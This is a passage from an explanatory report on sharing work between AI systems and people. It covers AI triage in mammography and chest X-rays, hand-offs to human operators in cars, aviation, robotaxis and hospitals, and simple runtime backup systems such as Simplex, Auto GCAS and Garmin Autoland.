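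The AI sorted the images into three groups. It tagged the least suspicious 57% as normal and left most of the others unmarked. A "safety net" covered the most suspicious images, about 1.5% of the total. The radiologist first read these without any warning. If she called one normal, the system reopened the case, showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Like the alerts at Penda's clinics in Kenya, the warning came after her own judgment.

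Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the AI software, the safety net activated 3,959 times. In many of these cases the radiologist had already seen a problem, so the system showed only 2,233 warnings. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 warnings, and 204 of the women involved had cancer, about one cancer for every 11 warnings shown. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some. They do not yet know how many of the 1,156 women whose warnings radiologists rejected had cancer.

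PRAIM also gives a rare count of an AI's confident errors. The system tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. To find these cancers, the radiologists discussed 8,032 of the examinations and recalled 1,905 women, about 95 for each cancer.

The count includes only the errors that people caught, and the tag may have made people less likely to catch them. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on an unmarked one. In the comparison group, both radiologists read without the AI software and found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. Chance or differences between the groups could explain the gap, but so could automation bias. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce unnecessary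 recalls through automation bias.

Overall, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and recalled about the same number of women. The evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it for the cases tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which the researchers had to adjust for statistically. More than half of the extra cancers were an early, non-invasive type that might never have become dangerous. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the system.

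Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. This would be true deferral, with coverage of about 57%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found in this group, but it cannot include those that both the AI and the radiologists missed. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images just as well if they saw only the harder ones.

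### Assigning cases or sharing predictions

Instead of dividing the cases, a hospital could show every AI prediction to a radiologist and let her combine it with her own judgment. In theory this should be better, because she can always ignore the prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their study, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

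The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, although seeing the clinical history did. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Radiologists who saw the predictions also took about 4% longer.

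Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the two as separate evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI, which has picked up the same shadow, also gives 40%. If its prediction adds nothing to what she saw, she should stay at 40%. If she treats it as independent evidence, the rules of probability give 80%. Even if she gives it only a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would get, her estimate rises to about 51%, and she may order a test because she counted the same shadow twice.

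This finding is compatible with the experiments in which people followed wrong advice too readily, because a person can undervalue an AI on average and still follow its wrong advice in particular cases. The radiologists also differed from one another, and 48% of them did better with the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to work out who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, this depended on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it cost a great deal, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, showing them the prediction would be worthwhile far more often, so better training could change how cases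 should be divided.

This result was calculated from experimental data, and no hospital has used it to assign patients to one reader or another. The calculation covers one condition at a time and uses a 2019 AI that estimates probabilities from images. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the conclusion may not hold for generative AI, which can explain its reasoning and answer questions.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a related experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, did test the division of cases directly, though on a safer task. Members of the public judged whether factual statements were true, with estimates from GPT-4o. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people received those it rated 33% to 69% likely to be true.

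| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Divided cases, with people not seeing the AI's estimate | 74.7% |
| Divided cases, with people seeing it | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than using the AI alone or giving people AI help on every statement. Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's estimate made almost no difference.

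The advantage shrank when the researchers calculated the effect of using a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of statements worth passing to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over using the AI alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. This favours using a more capable AI over dividing the cases, at least for tasks in which people have little information that the AI lacks. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment could contribute more because they could use the clinical history, but giving a newer AI the same history would remove part of that advantage.

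## Handing over a task in progress

A hand-off happens in the middle of a task, when a car is already moving or a patient is halfway through a treatment. Whoever takes over has to catch up while the task continues, whereas a deferred case can usually wait in the physician's queue because nobody has acted on it yet.

A hand-off has four steps. Someone or something must notice that it is needed, reach a person able to take over in time, and convey the state of the task correctly. The person must then act rightly on it. Suppose these steps succeed 95%, 98%, 97% and 95% of the time, with each rate counted only among the hand-offs that got that far. The chance that the whole hand-off succeeds is

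0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.858

About 14% of hand-offs fail, although none of the four steps fails more than 5% of the time. Making one step perfect helps only a little. For example, if every request reached someone in time, 12.5% of hand-offs would still fail. Bringing the total below 1% would require each step to succeed about 99.75% of the time. A failed hand-off does not have to cause an accident if a simple backup can bring the task to a safe stop.

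A more capable model helps by needing fewer hand-offs. At these rates, a system that requests 1,000 a year has about 142 failures, and a better model that requests 500 has about 71. But people who seldom take over get less practice, as Bainbridge warned, so they may become worse at taking over as the model improves.

### How long drivers need

Researchers have measured handover times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves but may require the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake by more than 10%.

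An earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, which the review cites, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably testers already watching the road.

People take longer to resume control when there is no emergency. Drivers in a simulator study needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The researchers' paper, *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), also reports that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and less predictably.

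The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need, because a minority of drivers are very slow. Suppose nine drivers in ten need two seconds to take over and the tenth needs ten. A seven-second warning is more than twice the average of 2.8 seconds, but it is still too short for one driver in ten.

Longer warnings require the car to detect the problem from farther away.

| Time before the driver acts | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
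| --- | --- |
| 2.7 seconds (average in the earlier analysis) | 91 metres |
| 7 seconds (a common warning in experiments) | 233 metres |
| 15 seconds (the longest warning recommended in the studies Liang and colleagues tabulate) | 500 metres |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest driver in the simulator study) | 857 metres |

A car may be able to give such notice before a motorway exit, but not before a child runs into the road.

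Drivers also respond faster when they have less warning. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took 2.10 seconds on average to respond with five seconds of warning, and 2.89 seconds with seven. A quick response doesn't show that the warning was long enough, because hurried drivers tend to overreact. Even with seven seconds, drivers in the experiment had a poor grasp of the situation.

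Warning drivers too early can also cause trouble, because they may mistake the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need to take over, using sensors on the wheel and pedals and a camera pointed at the driver's face, and then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning times were six seconds longer than the average takeover time. The prediction is the difficult part, and measures of a driver's mental state, such as heart rate, are still at an early stage.

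Regulators also place requirements on the car. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. According to a summary by MarkLines, an automotive information service, the car must switch off films and other distractions on its own screens when it asks the driver to take over, and it must be able to stop if the driver does not respond.

### Air France Flight 447

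A person can take over within seconds and still misread the situation. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two co-pilots immediately announced that he had the controls.

According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the co-pilot then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the co-pilot kept pulling back for most of the descent. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the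 autopilot disconnected, but he did not identify the problem either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the hand-off began, killing all 228 people aboard.

The first two steps worked, since the automation detected the fault and two pilots were already at the controls. But the transfer of information was poor. The crew received a series of messages about systems that had stopped working, but no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The warnings then became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated it as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose enough to restart the warning.

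The last step also failed, because nobody carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to hold a set pitch and engine thrust. BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

BEA also examined 13 earlier losses of airspeed on similar aircraft, and the crews kept control in all of them. The accident therefore does not show that such hand-offs usually fail. But even if the 13 cases were a fair sample, the failure rate could still be as high as about 21%.

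If the autopilot had announced the faulty readings and held pitch and thrust steady for another minute, the crew would probably have had a much easier task. This small increase in the autopilot's capability would have made the hand-off less sudden.

### When requests arrive together

Operators can save staff by having one person stand ready for many machines. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer specific questions from the cars, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. The car hands over only one decision and keeps the task of driving, but it may stand still until an agent answers.

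One agent for every 43 cars is ample if the cars' requests for help are independent. For example, if each car in a fleet of 3,000 needs one of 70 agents 1% of the time, an average of 30 cars need help at once, and the number practically never exceeds 70. But a shared cause can produce many requests at the same time, just as it can disable several redundant pumps.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused "a concentrated spike" in requests and then a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the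 service and told the cars to pull over.

City officials gave figures for the disruption at a hearing in March. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Some other accounts say that more than 1,500 separate cars stopped. That would be about half the fleet Waymo reported nationwide two months later, so some cars probably stopped more than once.

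The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire.

City dispatchers trying to report the problem also had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) contrasts this with a California law that, from July 2026, requires operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

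A queue of this kind grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose all 70 agents could help San Francisco and each request took one minute. The agents could keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 100 a minute the queue would grow by 30 every minute, and after 20 minutes 600 cars would be waiting. The last of them would wait almost nine minutes. A fast connection does not help much, because the wait comes from the shortage of agents and not from Waymo's typical delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds each way.

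Waiting cars can also block one another. In a commentary on the outage, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that this had happened to some robotaxis. An agent who answers one car at a time may not be able to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. On this view, the number of cars on the road should depend on how many the staff can help in a bad hour, which may be far fewer than on an average day.

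Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now alert the whole fleet to an outage, so that cars cross dark intersections without sending one. Waymo also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents and set up a system for prioritizing problems. Its representatives would not say how many people it had added.

The software change makes the cars more capable but also removes a human check. Whether that makes dark intersections safer depends on how often the agents used to correct a car's plan. Outsiders cannot judge this. None of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Ed Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

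The next shared cause may also be one that nobody has prepared the cars for. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), which is close to what Koopman had recommended. The published accounts do not show whether the remote staff were overloaded.

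Hospitals could face the same kind of surge. If an AI system renews prescriptions only when it can read a recent blood test, a fault in the laboratory's computers would send every renewal to the physicians within the same hour, when they would probably be busy dealing with that fault.

### Readback and three-part communication

Reaching a person quickly does not help if the person gives the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus,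 and nobody was hurt.

When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to climb to 9,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude with the aircraft's call sign, which is called a readback. The controller listens and corrects any mistake. The readback can reveal that the pilot misheard the number, that the wrong aircraft answered, or that the controller misspoke.

The formula for a single check applies to readbacks. If pilots mishear 1% of instructions and controllers catch 80% of the faulty readbacks, 0.2% of instructions are misheard and not corrected. In the 1990s, Kim Cardosi studied recorded radio traffic for the FAA and found that pilots made readback errors in fewer than 1% of cases, and that controllers missed some of them.

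A readback works only if the sender's reply gets through. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM co-pilot read back a route clearance and added that the aircraft was "now at takeoff". The controller said "OK" and then told the crew to wait. At that moment a Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard only the "OK" clearly. The two aircraft collided in fog, and 583 people died. Controllers and pilots now say "takeoff" only when a controller gives or cancels permission to take off.

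Nuclear plants use three-part communication, in which the person who gives an instruction must confirm that it was repeated correctly. The US Department of Energy describes it in its *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009). A supervisor says, "Close valve two bravo." The operator repeats the instruction, including the exact name of the valve. The supervisor answers, "That is correct," and only then does the operator act. If the supervisor hears the wrong valve name, she says so and starts again.

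Both routines check that the message arrived, but not that it was true. If the supervisor has chosen the wrong valve, she will hear her own mistake repeated accurately and will probably confirm it. In Austin, a readback such as "You answered that the signals are off, so the car will pass the bus" might have caught a slip of the finger, but it would have been less useful if the agent had misread the picture. A second agent who looked at the video without seeing the first answer would have been a better check, and the car could have waited safely for one.

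### The I-PASS study

Hospital shift changes involve far more information than an altitude. A doctor going home may hand over a dozen patients, each with a history, a plan and some unfinished tests. I-PASS is a routine for this conversation, named after its five parts. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is (illness severity), summarizes the case (patient summary), lists what remains to be done (action list), and explains what might go wrong and how to respond (situation awareness and contingency plans). The incoming doctor then restates the main points and asks questions (synthesis by receiver). This works like a readback, but the receiver must decide which points matter.

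Starmer and colleagues tested the routine at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). They compared the six months before the programme with the six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Nurses trained for the research searched records and incident reports for possible errors, and physicians classified these without knowing which period each case came from.

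| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, or about one fewer harmful event for every 70 admissions. Spoken hand-offs still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals in the study. No hospital kept the old routine throughout as a comparison, so other improvements could explain part of the change. The small, nonsignificant change in unpreventable harm suggests that the patients had not simply become less ill. The programme also included workshops, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the five-part routine itself.

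Later work found that the routine spreads well, but the evidence on patient outcomes is weaker. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023), Starmer and colleagues followed 32 hospitals. The share of hand-offs in which the receiver restated the main points rose from about a third to more than 80%. Clinicians reported 47% fewer harmful events related to hand-offs. These reports came from people who knew they had adopted a new routine, so they are less reliable than the 2014 searches.

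*Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018), by Parent and colleagues, reports a trial that introduced a version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units in random order. Fewer trainees said a poor hand-off had left them unprepared for a shift, but the trial found no effect on how long patients stayed in intensive care or how long they needed a ventilator.

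### Hand-offs with language models

I-PASS still depends on a tired doctor to remember what matters, but a language model can draft the hand-off from the patient's record. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman and colleagues used a model to produce notes for 1,600 emergency patients. The model's notes scored higher than the physicians' own on automated measures of detail and similarity to the record. However, three emergency physicians who read a sample of 50 rated the model's notes lower for patient safety, at 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.50 for the physicians' notes. They found no critical risk in any of the model's notes.

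*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) reviews several more recent studies that are closer to ordinary practice. In a study by Genes and colleagues, emergency staff who reviewed AI-written summaries found omissions and mischaracterised facts. Chen and colleagues introduced AI drafts of nursing hand-offs in several hospitals and saved documentation time, but they restricted what the model could write and required a nurse to verify it. A nurse who verifies a finished draft can be influenced by it, like any reviewer who sees the answer first, and can't easily notice a fact that the draft leaves out.

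A summary of the record also omits anything nobody recorded. Bishop and colleagues therefore combine a system log, which is precise but omits conversations and intentions, with notes from the outgoing worker, who knows about these but forgets things.

Their system first turns both sources into simple statements of fact, such as "Lily is in Room 1" or "Lily needs medication". Ordinary code does this for the log, and a language model rewrites the worker's notes into fixed sentence patterns that code can read. The system then compares the two sets and marks each of the worker's facts as new, confirmed by the log or in conflict with it. When facts conflict, it keeps both versions. Next it removes facts that later events have made obsolete, such as "Lily needs medication" once she has received it. Finally, a language model writes the report.

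Bishop and colleagues tried this on 13 unfinished tasks from a video game, in which players fetched items and messages for five "patients" before time ran out. They estimated how much searching each report would save the next player and how much misinformation it contained. Combining the log and the notes preserved more useful information than using either alone. When a language model wrote its report directly from the same log and notes, the report contained about as much useful information but substantially more misinformation.

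This is good evidence that how designers arrange a model can matter in a hand-off, because both methods used the same model. It is weak evidence about hospitals, since the sample was small and no second player took over from the reports. The system tracked which facts came from the log and which came only from the worker's memory, but the final reports did not label them. Those labels would matter in a hospital, where a nurse would want to know if a reported drug allergy rests on one person's recollection.

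In these studies, the model wrote a note for two people. When the AI system itself has been doing the task, its account of the work may contain the error that made the hand-off necessary. For example, an agent that has wrongly recorded a prescription as sent will report that it was sent. A report built from the pharmacy's log would not repeat that mistake.

The receiver also needs time to understand the report. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines an invented airport where AI recommends a landing order to a busy controller. The failures it lists include a recommendation that keeps changing and one that takes too long to understand. The controller may ignore the system from then on, or follow it without understanding. This is an engineering analysis of what could happen, without measurements,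 but Flight 447's crew faced a similar problem with their stream of messages.

Hand-offs in the other direction, from a person to an AI agent, need a different kind of readback. A language model can repeat an instruction word for word and still act on it wrongly, so accurate repetition is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be from a pilot. The sender learns more if the agent lists the steps it will take and what would make it stop. If a nurse tells an agent to "hold the evening dose", the list would show whether it plans to delay the dose or cancel it.

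### What a verified hand-off must contain

These cases suggest that a verified hand-off needs five things. The table applies them to the patient whose diabetes drug has become dangerous, supposing that an AI agent found the blood test while arranging the renewal.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Current state | Yesterday's test shows failing kidneys. The patient still has tablets at home, and no renewal has gone out. |
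| What was tried | The agent has messaged the patient twice and received no reply. |
| What is uncertain | A hospital doctor may already have told her to stop. The record does not show it. |
| Next deadline | She normally takes her next tablet at 8 p.m. |
| Explicit acceptance | Dr Shah replies, "I will phone her before eight and tell her whether to take it." The system checks this against the request and confirms. |

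The list of what was tried keeps Dr Shah from sending a third message and waiting for a reply. She can work out what to ask from the uncertainty. Without the deadline, she might reasonably leave the case until morning.

Responsibility passes only when the recipient accepts the case. An alert on a screen may go unseen, and a read receipt shows only that somebody opened it. Until Dr Shah accepts, the agent should keep the case and try another physician, leaving enough time for the backup to work if nobody answers. Her reply also has to be specific, because "OK" would not have shown whether she had noticed the deadline.

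A driver with seven seconds to take over can't go through five items. In fast hand-offs, a display has to give the person most of the information before the request comes, by always showing what the automation is doing and where its estimates are uncertain. The request can then be very short, like the TCAS instruction to climb. If the task is too complicated for that, the operator needs either a person who follows it throughout or a machine that can keep the situation stable for longer.

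Nobody appears to have tested all five items together in hand-offs from AI systems to people, so an operator would have to measure the results itself. It could run unannounced drills and record which of the four steps failed. By the rule for clean test runs, the operator would need about 300 drills without a failure to show that fewer than 1% of hand-offs fail. Some of the drills would have to arrive at the same time, because 300 successes spread over a quiet month would not have shown how hand-offs would go during San Francisco's blackout.

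## Simple backup systems that limit what the AI can do

Engineers often use a simple backup system to keep the task safe if nobody accepts a hand-off in time. The backup does much less than the AI, but engineers can check it thoroughly. This method is called runtime assurance because the safety comes from watching the system while it runs.

The best-known simple backup system is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, runs the system. A simple monitor tracks how close the system is to a safety boundary, and a simple backup controller takes over when the boundary is near. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the idea to engineers who wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems without trusting them. The switching rule must be designed for each system.

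*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that this design's main attraction is safety that doesn't depend on the main controller, provided the monitor and backup work. An operator can then install a new model without verifying the backup again, whereas test results for the model go out of date with every update. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the engineers described the vehicle, and it covers only the dangers they built the monitor to detect.

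### When the backup must take over

The monitor must act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. Designers therefore identify the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe, which *Certified Control* (2021) calls the recovery region. The switch must come early enough for the backup to recover from any state the AI can reach before the backup takes effect.

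For a car travelling at speed v that brakes at rate b after a delay t, the distance needed is

stopping distance = v²/(2b) + vt

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, plus 10 m for a half-second detection delay. But the AI may still be accelerating during that half second. At 3 m/s², the car would reach 21.5 m/s and need about 57 m in total. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², a car at a steady 20 m/s needs 77 m. A monitor set to act at 50 m would be too late in both cases, even though every component worked as designed.

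Designers can calculate the recovery region in advance or have the monitor keep simulating what would happen if the backup took over now. Simulation adapts better to changing surroundings, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. Designers must also decide when to return control to the AI. If the AI regains control as soon as the car is back inside the boundary, it may drive straight out again, and control can switch rapidly between the AI and the backup.

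The arithmetic shows what each part contributes:

accident rate = how often the AI needs rescuing × chance that the rescue fails

If the AI needs its backup once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails one time in 1,000, an accident happens about once in a million hours. Halving either rate, through a better model or a better backup, halves the accident rate. The backup's failure rate has to be estimated from the situations in which the AI gets into trouble, because these may be harder than average. For example, fog that hides a pedestrian from the AI may also hide her from the backup.

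Recognising what a self-driving car should brake for is more complex than applying the brakes, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect the car's guard to need AI too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes that a vehicle's learned and verified parts work together to perceive its surroundings. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, passed limited information from the backup to the main controller to reduce unnecessary takeovers. Such cooperation may make the system more useful, but designers then have to show that an error in the learned part can't disable the monitor.

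### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

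In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the unverified controller. The system uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began immediately, and it starts the recovery when that path comes too close to the ground. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from their training.

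The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. The Boeing 737 MAX's original MCAS lacked comparable protection against a faulty sensor.

To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, so Auto GCAS has to act within that window.

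The designers accepted this because one pilot had told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Interfering rarely helps make the backup effective, because pilots are more likely to leave it on. Suppose a cautious version would prevent every crash, but one pilot in ten gets annoyed and switches it off. If all pilots face the same risk, that version prevents only 90% of crashes, while a less intrusive version that every pilot leaves on prevents 98%.

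The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the total as 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that three F-22s were also saved. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two of the cases, over a Nevada test range, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

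These results are impressive for one simple manoeuvre, but they don't give a success rate because the tallies leave out crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths, but not the rest, such as those from engine failures.

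### Emergency autoland

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds, but Garmin's Autoland has to finish the flight because a pilot who has had a stroke can't take back control. Anyone aboard can start Autoland by pressing a button, and it can also activate by itself. It selects an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

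Regulators first certified Garmin Autoland in May 2020, and by October 2026 it had only one recorded activation in a real emergency, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). On December 20, 2025, it landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver with two pilots and no passengers aboard. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers, ABC News reported in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). But neither pilot was incapacitated. After a problem with the cabin pressure, they deliberately let the system land the aircraft, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

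One success is very weak evidence of reliability. By the rule for clean test runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. The evidence for trusting Autoland therefore comes from the design work and test landings behind its certification, not from its service record. Most backups that are rarely used have this problem, which is another reason to keep them simple enough to verify.

Autoland is much more complex than Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between controllers that only recover from danger and those that also complete the rest of the task, and Autoland belongs to the second group. A backup that must operate alone for longer needs more capabilities, so there is more to verify.

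On a small aircraft with one pilot, Autoland adds protection where there was none. On an airliner whose second pilot is asleep, a similar system could help if the remaining pilot collapsed, but it would not cross-check that pilot's decisions.

### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM turned this approach into rules for designers in 2017 and revised them in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard is mainly for unmanned aircraft, although its first worked example is a ground-collision system in which the pilot is the "unassured function". The AI can be a commercial product whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The monitor, the switch, the backup and the component that screens their data must meet the level of assurance the hazard requires.

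The rules require designers to account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Designers may rely on the arrangement only where the monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. If a drone's monitor works at night but its landing routine needs daylight, the drone is unprotected at night. The switch must pass on commands from exactly one source at any time, so the aircraft never receives conflicting orders like those the Tupolev's crew heard over Überlingen.

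ASTM also advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate, but leaves the number to them. It warns against using a backup to make up for a badly designed AI component. A delivery aircraft that keeps falling back on its landing routine may be safe, but it will complete few deliveries.

### Why vehicles are easier than patients

All of these systems need a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. A car can stop, an aeroplane can climb away from the ground or circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it clear of others. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection drone for mines that retraces its path and lands after a failure, such as losing its signal. The engineers still had to consider that a collision could start a fire or an explosion. Whether a state is safe also depends on the surroundings. In San Francisco, for example, stalled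 robotaxis blocked an ambulance.

Another advantage of vehicles is that a computer can measure speed and distance many times a second and use physics to predict where the vehicle will be next.

Medicine often lacks both a safe fallback and a danger that is easy to measure. If a system blocks the renewal of a diabetes drug because the patient's kidneys are failing, it protects her from the drug but may leave her blood sugar uncontrolled. Someone with epilepsy who suddenly goes without medicine may have a seizure. The danger is harder to measure because a patient may have a kidney test only every few months, and no instrument detects a doctor's missed diagnosis.

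Farrell and colleagues describe a system for sorting emergency patients. It applies rules written by clinicians and suggests diagnoses and tests, but a clinician makes the final judgment. This is the usual compromise, and it makes the clinician the backup, with the weaknesses of any human reviewer.

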